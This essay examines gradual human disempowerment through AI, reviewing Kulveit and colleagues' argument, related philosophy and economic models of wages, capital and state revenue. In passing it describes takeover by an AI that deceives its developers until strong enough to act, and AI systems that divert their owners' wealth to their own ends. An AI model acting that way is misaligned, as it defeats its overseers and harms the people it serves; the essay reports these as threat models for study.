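# Gradual human disempowerment: how it could happen and whether AI is the main cause

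## What is gradual disempowerment, and where does the idea come from?

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the large systems that shape people's lives, such as the economy, the state and culture. Influence here means people's ability, alone or together, to change what these systems do. The loss doesn't require a coup or machine rebellion, and it may become permanent. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) had described such slow losses for years, but most of the current debate dates from January 2025, when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that incremental progress in AI could cause one.

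Suppose that in some country AI systems do nearly all the paid work. Citizens have kept all their rights, but their choices change very little. Elections take place on schedule and the shops are full. A new government wins on a promise to reorganise the hospitals, but its officials do not understand the software that runs them well enough to change it, and each attempt makes the waiting lists longer. A company's board overrules the AI that sets its strategy, but the AI had the better plan, so the share price falls and the board backs down within the month. Households still choose between brands, but their spending is a small share of total sales, so few firms plan around it. The treasury collects most of its money from companies that employ almost nobody.

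The examples of the overruled board and the baffled officials come from *Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Kulveit and colleagues also describe countries whose citizens keep voting but don't control the country's direction.

Gradual disempowerment differs from an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. A takeover involves an agent with a plan, often an AI system that deceives its developers until it is strong enough to act. Gradual disempowerment also differs from deliberate misuse, in which people use AI for a harmful end such as a cyberattack or a new weapon. In the imagined country, every AI system does what its operator asks. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humans could lose control of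 the future even if AI systems faithfully followed the goals of the people running them. His personal estimate was a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. 80,000 Hours gives no figure, says it is very uncertain, and finds it hard to separate the gradual route from the danger of misaligned AI, meaning AI systems whose aims differ from those their developers or users intend.

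### The argument in six claims

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to societal systems, which are large arrangements of people, rules and machines, such as economies, states and cultures. A societal system is aligned to the degree that it produces what people want. Their argument has six steps. Most are empirical claims, but some include a definition or a value judgement.

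1. Today's economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want. This is empirical. 80,000 Hours concedes wars and pollution, and sets against them the long growth of population, wealth and life expectancy.
2. Two things keep the systems that way: deliberate human acts such as voting and buying, and the systems' need for human work and thought. The division into two is a definition. That both have real effects is an empirical claim about causes.
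3. As the systems come to need less human work and thought, both supports weaken, and the systems drift away from what people want. This is an empirical prediction, and the hardest of the six to test in advance.
4. Existing incentives already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than human staff do. The first half is an observation about the present and the second a forecast.
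5. Drift in one system spreads to the others, as when firms use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and grow wealthier as a result. This is empirical, and history offers plenty of material.
6. If the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps for good, and this would be an existential catastrophe. The outcome is a forecast. Calling it a catastrophe is a value judgement.

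The argument depends heavily on the need for human work. If voting and buying were enough to keep an economy and a state serving people, people could lose their jobs to automation and still keep most of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues reject this, arguing that societal systems have stayed aligned with human interests *only* because economies, states and cultures could not thrive without human participation. Rising wealth and longer lives do not establish that "only". These gains could have come about because rulers and employers needed healthy workers, but also because science produced most of them or because voters secured them. A weaker claim, that the need for people has been one large support among several, would still give cause for concern but would make the final step less certain.

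The argument also depends on a premise that the list treats as an "if", that machines become more competitive than people in almost every social role. Kulveit and colleagues include labour, decision-making, art and even companionship. Organisations must then replace the people. Competitive pressure is the reason to expect this, since a firm, state or person that keeps humans in a role is at a disadvantage when rivals do not. 80,000 Hours makes the process easier to believe by adding that the first firms and politicians to hand decisions to AI do not experience a loss of power, because they beat their rivals, who then copy them.

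*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could end humanity's prospects, counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet either condition. If a country ran its hospitals on software nobody understood, it would have a serious problem, but it would not be permanently disempowered if it could still train people and rebuild the old arrangements at some cost.

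### Explicit and implicit alignment

Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts. A customer who chooses one café over another gives the first a reason to keep making good coffee and the second a reason to improve. Voting influences governments in a similar way, though more slowly and less precisely.

Implicit alignment comes from a system's need for human work and thought, and no one has to intend it. A bakery owner who needs six workers must pay wages they will accept and keep the bakery safe enough that they come back, even if the owner cares nothing for their welfare. Similarly, a state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated, whatever its rulers think of them. People easily overlook implicit alignment because every large society so far has had it.

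The two kinds depend on each other. A strike is a deliberate act, but it has force only because the employer needs the strikers. A boycott needs customers with money to withhold, and most people get their money from wages. So if a society stopped needing human labour, people would lose the implicit kind, and the deliberate acts would still be possible but less effective.

The account is ambiguous throughout about whether implicit alignment means alignment with people's interests or with their preferences. The January 2025 abstract uses the word "interests", but *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the version published at a machine-learning conference that July, uses "preferences" in the same place. The two differ when AI changes what people want. If people learn to enjoy whatever their machines supply, their preferences are satisfied, but someone who cares about their interests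 may still think they have lost something.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, one much worse than the other. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people's share of influence falls, though they may grow richer or safer. For example, an early employee might own 10% of a small company. If the company's value grows a hundredfold while new investors reduce the employee's share to 1%, the holding is worth ten times as much, but the employee no longer decides anything. Similarly, a whole population's income could rise while it has less influence over what the economy produces and for whom. In politics, an efficient automated state might protect its citizens better than any before it but respond less to what they want.

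In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. A tenant faces a milder version when richer newcomers bid up rent and food prices beyond what the tenant's pay can cover. In the extreme case, automated firms bid up the price of land and energy for their own purposes, and nobody with power has a reason to restrain them.

The usual measures of progress, such as income per person or life expectancy, would reflect absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment, and might even rise during the latter. The claim that relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment also needs an argument. Someone who has just become ten times richer is in no obvious danger of hunger, but they might have too little say to block a later decision that takes the gains away. Some readers will not mind relative disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a society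 of happy people managed by benevolent AI might look like a utopia.

### Three senses of losing power

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws on the philosophy of power to distinguish three senses of "disempowerment". Philosophers separate power *over* people from power *to* do things. One person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Such power can be harmless. For example, a good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. When the power is illegitimate, Bales calls it domination.

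Power *to* is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. Most important here is the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and some purpose. Bales calls the loss of that capacity incapacitation. The remaining sense, disenfranchisement, applies to humanity as a whole, and is the extent to which humans lack influence over the course of civilisation. Bales gives the example of a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live very well on them, but have no say in nearly everything that happens because AI systems are building a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy.

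The gradual scenario mainly concerns disenfranchisement. Relative disempowerment is nearly the same thing, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation. Domination fits less well because it requires somebody who holds the power. The board members in the imagined country give way because every alternative costs more, not because a machine compels them. However, Bales notes a view on which the ability to control people illegitimately is domination even if nobody uses it. On that view, a country whose AI systems *could* coerce its citizens would already be a case of domination.

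Under this definition, disenfranchisement is a loss to the species, so a world ruled by a single human dictator would not count, since a human would still be choosing. Its problem would be power concentration, in which a few humans gain influence at the expense of all others. Bales also places AI that shapes people's beliefs and preferences just outside the definition, while granting that it raises similar problems. Kulveit and colleagues count culture among the systems that people could lose, so their concern is somewhat broader than disenfranchisement.

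Bales wrote about takeover and set the gradual route aside, but briefly described how AI might spread into so many activities that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or shape. A footnote adds that many AI systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. Kulveit and colleagues took up a similar case nine months later.

Later papers have drawn two further distinctions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates control over AI systems from control over the things people care about. In its framework, humanity could keep control over those things even after losing direct control of AI systems, so that loss alone would not prove disempowerment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) deals with individual chatbot users, who may come away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. It treats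 gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and structural form, in which people have fewer and fewer ways to act on the systems around them.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that humanity could lose its future slowly is older than today's AI. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Most of the examples were sudden disasters, which Bostrom called "bangs". But the list also included "whimpers", in which a civilisation more advanced than ours evolves, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have almost disappeared. Competition drives this change. In a race to colonise space, for instance, the winners would be those who put all their resources into further expansion, leaving none for the things that made expansion worthwhile.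 Bostrom thought this might take a very long time and still matter now, because it could be impossible to stop once it had begun.

Bostrom's whimper needs no AI and is far in the future. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a slow loss that would come much sooner, with machine learning playing the central part. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce *reported* crime than actual crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so the measures diverge further from what people wanted them to represent. In his scenario, people notice the gap for a while and correct it with better measures and new rules. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning and have to be found by automated trial and error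 too. States that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", and it anticipates the claim that AI systems will chase bad incentives more effectively than people do. *What failure looks like* describes a world that has failed to make AI systems try to do what their operators want, and a second part of the essay describes influence-seeking systems causing a sudden breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, think the slow loss could happen even if that technical problem never leads to a betrayal, because a society that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them.

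Kasirzadeh (2024) draws the most careful contrast between sudden and slow catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The *decisive* hypothesis is that catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI far more capable than humans. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this second hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fabricated video has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society could survive any one of these problems, but together they weaken it so much that a modest shock could bring it down.

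Kasirzadeh's accumulation and the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe are both slow, and writers often conflate them. In the accumulation, most of the steps are recognisable harms, and the systems get weaker until they stop working. In the drift, many of the steps look like successes, and the systems may get stronger without ever breaking down, even as they operate less and less for people's sake. The two also need different remedies, since backup systems and slack would help a society survive a shock but would do little to restore its citizens' influence. An automated economy that can withstand any shock might also be one that citizens cannot redirect.

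*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows how the confusion arises. It defines "gradual or accumulative" loss of control as a weakening that continues until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. It then models a pathway with no such trigger, in which AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy and finally their means of survival. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also groups the two accounts, but on the better ground that both assume AI will keep improving without interruption. That fairly describes Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which requires machines that outcompete people almost everywhere.

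Writers also disagree about the word "catastrophe". The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves it for "a single decisive event", which excludes a gradual process however bad the result. The disagreement is mostly about wording, but it may help explain why earlier work on AI risk concentrated on sudden events.

The phrase was in use before 2025. Eisenpress (2024) used it in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, which asks whether an AI takeover might happen gradually and was written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. By October 2026 the phrase had reached television news. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* cites a researcher who calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

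How seriously to take that description depends on three questions. The first is how people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, and why they might fail to correct the loss. The second is whether the cause would be AI itself or the institutions, competition and older technologies that already exist when AI arrives. The third is what anyone gains by treating disempowerment as a matter of degree, when much of the writing about AI risk treats it as something that either happens or does not.

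## How could people lose influence over the economy?

People influence an economy mostly by working in it and by spending what they earn. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these everyday choices steer the economy far more than boycotts and strikes do. They describe four steps by which people could lose this influence.

The process begins when AI systems replace human labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work the machines could not do. An accountant with a calculator still had to decide which sums to do. In a 2018 paper that Kulveit and colleagues draw on, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued that AI could instead compete with people across nearly all cognitive work. Displaced workers would then have no better jobs to move to.

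Wages then fall as a share of total income, because the money firms once paid their staff goes to the owners of the AI systems, computer chips and power stations. A typical wage could still rise for some time, but more slowly than other incomes.

Next, household demand weakens. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and most families pay for it out of their wages. If wages shrink relative to the economy, and governments do not redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, households buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. Firms sell more to one another, and building data centres becomes a better investment than building kitchens.

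Finally, people could hand decisions about spending and investment to AI systems. A company might let software choose suppliers and screen job applicants, and a family might let an assistant do its shopping. People could lose influence this way even if wages held up. A well-paid surgeon would have little effect on which products succeed if a program did all the surgeon's buying and its choices poorly matched the surgeon's tastes.

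Some of these steps follow more surely than others. If machines do most of the work, wages will almost certainly become a smaller share of income. Whether household demand then weakens depends on who owns the machines, because households that own them will still have income to spend. Much of the dispute over the economic argument is about ownership.

### Why firms would replace people

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures on firms. The most familiar, competition, pushes firms to cut human oversight as well as human labour. If a freight company's managers approve every route its AI plans but rarely improve one, the approvals mostly cause delay. But a company whose managers catch expensive mistakes would win customers, so the pressure applies only where oversight costs more than it saves.

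AI is also easier to scale up. Training more radiologists takes years, but a firm can run more copies of a program as soon as it rents the computers. The copies run day and night, and one update improves them all. Investors like businesses that can grow this quickly.

Employing people is more heavily regulated than using AI. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while few comparable rules apply to software. A firm might replace a worker with a system that is no better and costs as much to run as the worker's wages, just to avoid payroll taxes. A government could remove this pressure more easily than the others by taxing human and machine work alike.

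The remaining pressure is falling investment in human skills, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If students expect AI to do most legal translation within five years, fewer of them will train as translators, and agencies will stop paying for courses. Good translators then become scarce, which gives agencies another reason to buy AI translation software. So the expectation can help bring about the replacement even if the software turns out worse than people hoped.

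### A model in which wages rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, worked out what replacement on this scale would do to wages. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, people can do all of the tasks, while machines can do only those below a certain level of difficulty, which keeps rising. Doing a great deal of one task does not make up for neglecting the others.

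Automation affects wages in two ways in this model. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work that only people can do. It also crowds workers into a shrinking set of tasks. Labour stops being scarce when

Φ / (1 − Φ) = K / L

where Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K is the stock of capital and L is the supply of labour. Beyond this point the human-only tasks cannot absorb everyone. Some people have to do jobs that machines also do, and the wage for everybody falls to what a machine earns for the same work.

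Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines able to do 61% of tasks and with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, which gives workers 66% of income. With their other starting values, and as long as labour is scarce, output is

Y = 0.5 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Holding capital at its starting level and raising only the fraction of automated tasks gives the following results.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
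|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

Output rises by 31% and the wage falls by 64%, although 18% of the tasks are still beyond the machines. Real capital would not stand still, of course. High returns would encourage people to invest, and more machines would make the remaining human work more valuable. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and simulate it in four scenarios:

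- Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2% a year, and wages roughly keep pace.
- Machines can do everything within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The economy goes on to grow by 18% a year, while wages stay flat.
- Machines can do everything within five years. Wages collapse after about three.
- Machines take over many tasks in a short burst, but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse, then start growing again around year nine, when investment has caught up.

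Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified chart of the 20-year scenario, in which wages rise at first and later collapse. The early rise would mislead anyone watching wages for a warning.

Whether wages collapse depends largely on whether people always have a harder task to move to. If they do, then under Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages collapse for good only if the stock of human-only tasks shrinks by more than 18% a year. If there is a limit to how hard human tasks get, machines eventually reach it and no rate of saving can prevent the collapse. Korinek (2024) adds in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that wages may fall even if machines never reach that limit, provided automation is fast enough.

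The model also rests on debatable assumptions. Korinek and Suh assume that the basic tasks never change, so a new occupation only recombines existing tasks. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, combines defining a goal, typing, reading and judging the result. If people can invent work made up of new basic tasks, the model is too pessimistic about wages. It is also too pessimistic if societies reserve enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, which Korinek and Suh show could keep wages growing. On the other hand, the basic version leaves out resources in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that take 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the slowest scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years.

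The assumption in Korinek and Suh's model that matters most for disempowerment is that a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse in the model, that household becomes much richer because it owns the machines. The results therefore support the claim that wages could fall as a share of income, but they do not show that household demand would weaken.

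### Has labour's share of income been stable?

Kulveit and colleagues say today's economy runs mainly on human labour, and support this by stating that labour's share of US GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The official figures contradict that statistic. One source they cite, the Penn World Table's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, begins only in 1950, when the share was 63%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* goes back to 1929 and counts only employees' pay and benefits. By that measure, the share rose from 49.5% in 1929 to 58.4% in 1970, then fell to 51.9% by 2024. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the share for all of 2026 is below 50%, it will be the first full year below that level since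 1929.

The share has fallen more steeply in a separate official series that covers businesses outside farming. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

So the premise is factually wrong, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument can survive without it. They need only the weaker claim that the economy has relied heavily on human labour, and a labour share of income that moves between a half and two-thirds is enough to support that. The decline in that share is a separate problem for them, because if it is a good guide to people's influence, Americans have been losing influence since about 2000, long before AI could do much office work.

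Most of the fall came before today's AI. On the measure that goes back to 1929, the share dropped from 56.6% in 2000 to 51.7% in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that year. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline. The share then fell by more than two points between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, thinks AI is at least partly responsible for this latest fall. That is plausible, but the speed of the fall is weak evidence for it, since the share also fell by nearly three points between 2020 and 2022.

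Some economists doubt that the decline in workers' share of income matters much. Long (2026), in *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, points out that income which does not go to wages need not go to shareholders. Between early 2015 and early 2026, US wages and salaries grew by 68%, while dividends and interest payments grew by only 52%. The fastest growth, 168%, was in profits that companies kept for reinvestment. Long makes a good case that shareholders are not receiving the share workers lost, but the case is weaker if the concern is influence, because managers rather than households decide how to use the profits a company keeps. A household can spend a dividend as it likes, but it can only get money from retained profits by selling its shares.

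### Jobs and decisions so far

Employment has not collapsed. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, US businesses outside farming produced 2.6% more with 0.2% more hours of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output per hour grew by 2.4%, and hourly pay by 0.7% after inflation. Workers were slightly better off but received a smaller share of output. This would be expected in the early stages of relative disempowerment, but also in an ordinary productivity boom in which pay takes a while to catch up.

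The clearest warning sign has been a 16% fall in employment in entry-level jobs that AI can partly do, but its timing does not fit AI as the cause. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) describes a 2026 study, led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh, which found that hiring conditions for these jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and that nearly half the fall in employment had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors doubt that companies could have automated hundreds of thousands of jobs in a few months. They think more likely causes are higher interest rates and cuts at large technology companies, which had hired heavily during the pandemic.

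These labour figures contrast sharply with what AI systems can now do. METR, which evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, summarised in ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026), looked at a wider range of work. It projected that by 2029 AI could complete most of the tasks studied at a minimally sufficient quality 80–95% of the time. The researchers expect this progress to be gradual rather than sudden.

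Another MIT study suggests that AI has changed employment so little partly because companies need time to put it to use, however good the model is. For *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) interviewed managers, technical leaders and workers at more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. The most mature AI projects usually combined several technologies and addressed a problem the company had been trying to solve for years. They often needed feedback from the staff who knew the work.

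Armstrong and Shah also provide some of the best evidence on delegated decisions. Where companies used generative AI, workers moved from carrying out tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for instance, went from talking to customers to overseeing a bot's conversations. The study found no consistent effect on the skills jobs require, so it neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that firms will stop investing in people.

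A supervisor may have a lot of influence or almost none. Armstrong and Shah compare the operators of nuclear power stations, who are well paid and must understand a complex system, with factory workers who mind automated machines for lower wages. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who supervise an AI agent by repeatedly approving its actions may pay less attention each time.

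Armstrong and Shah found that companies differed widely in how they used the same kind of technology, and concluded that employers have considerable discretion. This is evidence against the strong claim that competition leaves firms no choice. But these were large employers running early experiments, and it could take years for those that choose badly to lose out to competitors. The interviews also don't show how much of the economy's spending AI already directs. Official statistics cover income and ownership, but not whether a person or a program chose the supplier.

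### Would people live off their capital instead?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people can stop earning wages without losing economic power, because they own the machines. Suppose labour's share of income falls from 60% to zero and capital's share rises from 40% to 100%. If humans own all the capital, they still receive all the income. The owners would not need to be clever investors, since AI systems could invest for them.

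Davidson argues that if AI systems start earning wages too, they will have nothing left to save, because anyone can make more copies of an AI system and competition among the copies would push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on. Davidson adds that if they did earn more than that, governments could tax away over half of it and give it to people. A commenter on the post replied that similar reasoning would prove that companies never grow, because competition pushes their revenue down to their costs. In reality, some companies earn more than their costs and reinvest the surplus. Davidson accepted that AI wages would probably stay a little above the cost of the computers.

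Davidson also asks why competition would lead AI systems to own anything, since an owner who lets an AI run the business without oversight is just as competitive as an AI that owns the business. This seems right, and it exposes a gap in the original argument. All four pressures on firms are reasons to let machines do the work and the managing, but not to give them the profits.

Even if the objection holds for humanity as a whole, most people could still lose their economic influence. Davidson grants that only a small fraction of humans would own significant capital, and considers this high concentration of economic power more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. People whose only asset is their ability to work would have nothing to live on. Ordinary savers may also be unable to buy the most important assets. When Davidson's post appeared, most people in the United States and Canada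 had no legal way to invest in leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. As another participant noted, such rules exclude AI systems at least as firmly as people, so they explain why wealth might end up with a few humans, but not why humans as a whole would lose it.

Davidson suggests a remedy in which a government could give every citizen a sum of money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return. But living off investments is less secure than having a job. Workers who lose their savings can earn more. In a fully automated economy, people who lost their investments would have no wages to fall back on and might go hungry, like pensioners who lose their pensions. Everyone's income would depend on the state continuing to enforce their property rights, even though the state might itself get its revenue from AI profits and need its citizens less.

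Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, doubts that owners can keep up with a changing economy at all. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocracies owned nearly all the capital in most societies and controlled politics as well. They were perfectly placed to buy the factories and railways, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. Millidge gives several reasons:

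- The valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories. It could change again, from today's shares and buildings to computing power and to things that nobody can yet name.
- Nobody can buy a slice of everything. Index funds hold established companies, while new ones capture most of the growth in a technological revolution, and many of these need little outside money.
- Owners cannot charge for value they do not understand. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could take almost all of it as rent, but had no idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept the difference.
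- Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, so owning it brings little control.

Small losses also compound. If newcomers capture 1% of the total in each round of growth, the original owners hold only half after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than half of new value, and at that rate their share drops below 1% after seven rounds.

Some readers of the essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and others answered that these are only the families that survived. More importantly, the aristocrats lost out to people who were working for themselves. If, as one reader imagined, a fixed share of the industrialists and workers had devoted themselves entirely to enriching the aristocracy, the aristocrats would presumably have kept their share of the wealth. So Millidge's analogy works only if AI systems can accumulate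 wealth and use it for their own purposes. Millidge accepts this condition and says that businesses have little direct incentive to build such independent systems, but expects them to appear anyway through mistakes, hostile actors or a slow increase in autonomy. The point about managers does not depend on independent AI, because shareholders already struggle to control executives whose work they could understand if they tried.

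People might also keep legal ownership while the AI systems acting for them spend the money in ways that don't serve them. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the opposing view, imagines a world in which everyone has to use advanced AI to stay competitive, and the AI diverts more than 99% of the value to its own ends and passes the rest to its owner. Some people notice, use AI less and fall behind, while others persuade themselves that it does no harm. Davidson finds the story coherent but unlikely, partly because people could have millions of AI systems work on making AI more faithful.

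Jan Kulveit, replying to Davidson, compared this kind of ownership to the British monarch's relationship with His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. The tax authority still collects money in the king's name, as its predecessors did in the 13th century, but the king no longer has any real say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their powers quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and James II lost his throne, which sounds more like a takeover than a gradual loss. Still, the example shows that owners can keep legal title for centuries after they lose control.

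### How a small share could grow

As an illustration, suppose that people direct 95% of all capital, whoever legally owns it, and that this capital grows by 5% a year. The other 5% serves ends that no human chose and grows by 10% a year. It might belong to independent AI systems, or to people whose AI systems spend it badly. Nobody has measured the real figures.

| Year | Human-directed capital | Other capital | Human-directed share |
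|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 252 | 34 | 88% |
| 40 | 669 | 226 | 75% |
| 63 | 2,054 | 2,026 | 50% |
| 100 | 12,493 | 68,903 | 15% |

The two amounts are equal after about 63 years (ln(95/5) / ln(1.10/1.05)). By then, human-directed capital is about 22 times its starting size. People would have good reason to feel that things were going well, and their share would fall by only seven percentage points in the first 20 years.

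The result depends almost entirely on the gap between the growth rates. If the other capital grew by 6% a year instead of 10%, it would take more than 300 years to catch up, and if the rates were equal it never would. A gap could open even if both kinds of capital earned the same 10% return, because people have to live on theirs. If they spend half the return and reinvest the rest, their capital grows by 5%. Davidson would reply that some people will spend very little and keep pace, and that governments can tax. A tax that took half the return on the other capital would hold the human-directed share at 95%, as long as the government could find that capital and was willing to tax it.

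People who are 22 times richer might still be able to buy less land than before, because its supply is fixed, unlike that of manufactured goods. If the price of land rose in line with total capital, it would be about 42 times higher after 63 years. People could then afford 22 times as many manufactured goods but only about half as much land. Since they need land for food and housing, their relative disempowerment could eventually become absolute.

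## How could governments come to need their citizens less?

In a fully automated economy, people without wages would rely on the state to pay them an income or protect the investments they live on. They could vote for governments that promised to do so. But Kulveit and colleagues think elections may do less to keep a state working for its citizens than implicit alignment, which comes from the state needing them to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff its offices and obey most laws without being forced.

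The idea comes from research on how modern states developed. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that rulers who relied on their subjects for money and soldiers came under pressure to build institutions that responded to those subjects. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued in 1988 that rulers cannot afford to collect every tax by force, so they depend on people paying more or less willingly, which people are more likely to do when they get something in return. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to dictatorships, whose rulers need loyal police and have to worry about coups and uprisings.

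Being needed does not guarantee good treatment, though. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers, and Stalin's government needed enormous numbers of labourers and soldiers. Dependence gives people influence only when they can withhold what rulers need, for example by hiding income or deserting, and when rulers find it easier to satisfy them than to force them. So AI could reduce people's influence by replacing what they provide, or by making them easier to coerce while the state still needs them.

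### Taxes

Most governments get most of their money from people's work and spending. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, taxes on companies supplied only 11.5% of the average country's revenue in 2022 (Drago and Laine, *The Intelligence Curse*, 2025). So governments have a financial reason to invest in their people. Taxpayers also have some bargaining power, because they can evade taxes, move abroad or demand a say over spending.

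If wages shrink as a share of the economy, governments will have to raise more of their revenue from companies that build or use AI. They would then depend less on their citizens for money, and a tax revolt would be less of a threat because the protesters would have little tax to withhold.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that AI could enlarge the tax base and so let governments pay for more public goods without raising tax rates. That is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would have less reason to provide public goods, even if they could afford them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens, but the same worry applies. The money could support people who had lost their wages, but it would also make the government rely more on AI and less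 on them.

### Soldiers and police

A government that mistreats its people risks losing the loyalty of the soldiers and police who come from among them. They can overthrow the government, stand aside while others do it, or individually refuse orders. Autonomous drones could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and automated surveillance could let a small force find the organisers before a crowd gathers. People would then lose both the protection of soldiers who refuse orders and the threat of revolt, which has been their last resort.

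Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if someone controls them successfully, do not build rival power bases or disobey on grounds of conscience. A ruler with an automated army would still depend on maintaining that control and on the loyalty of the engineers who maintain the army.

No military is close to this, but the United States is reorganising part of its forces around autonomous weapons. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 and that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. It would bring scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November with a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

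The plan still depends on people. The memo directs the armed services to set up career fields in robotics, so for now drones are mainly changing which soldiers the military needs, rather than removing the need for them. However, with a smaller and more specialised force, fewer people would have to agree to carry out an order. A new combatant command also needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo adds that if Congress does not legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

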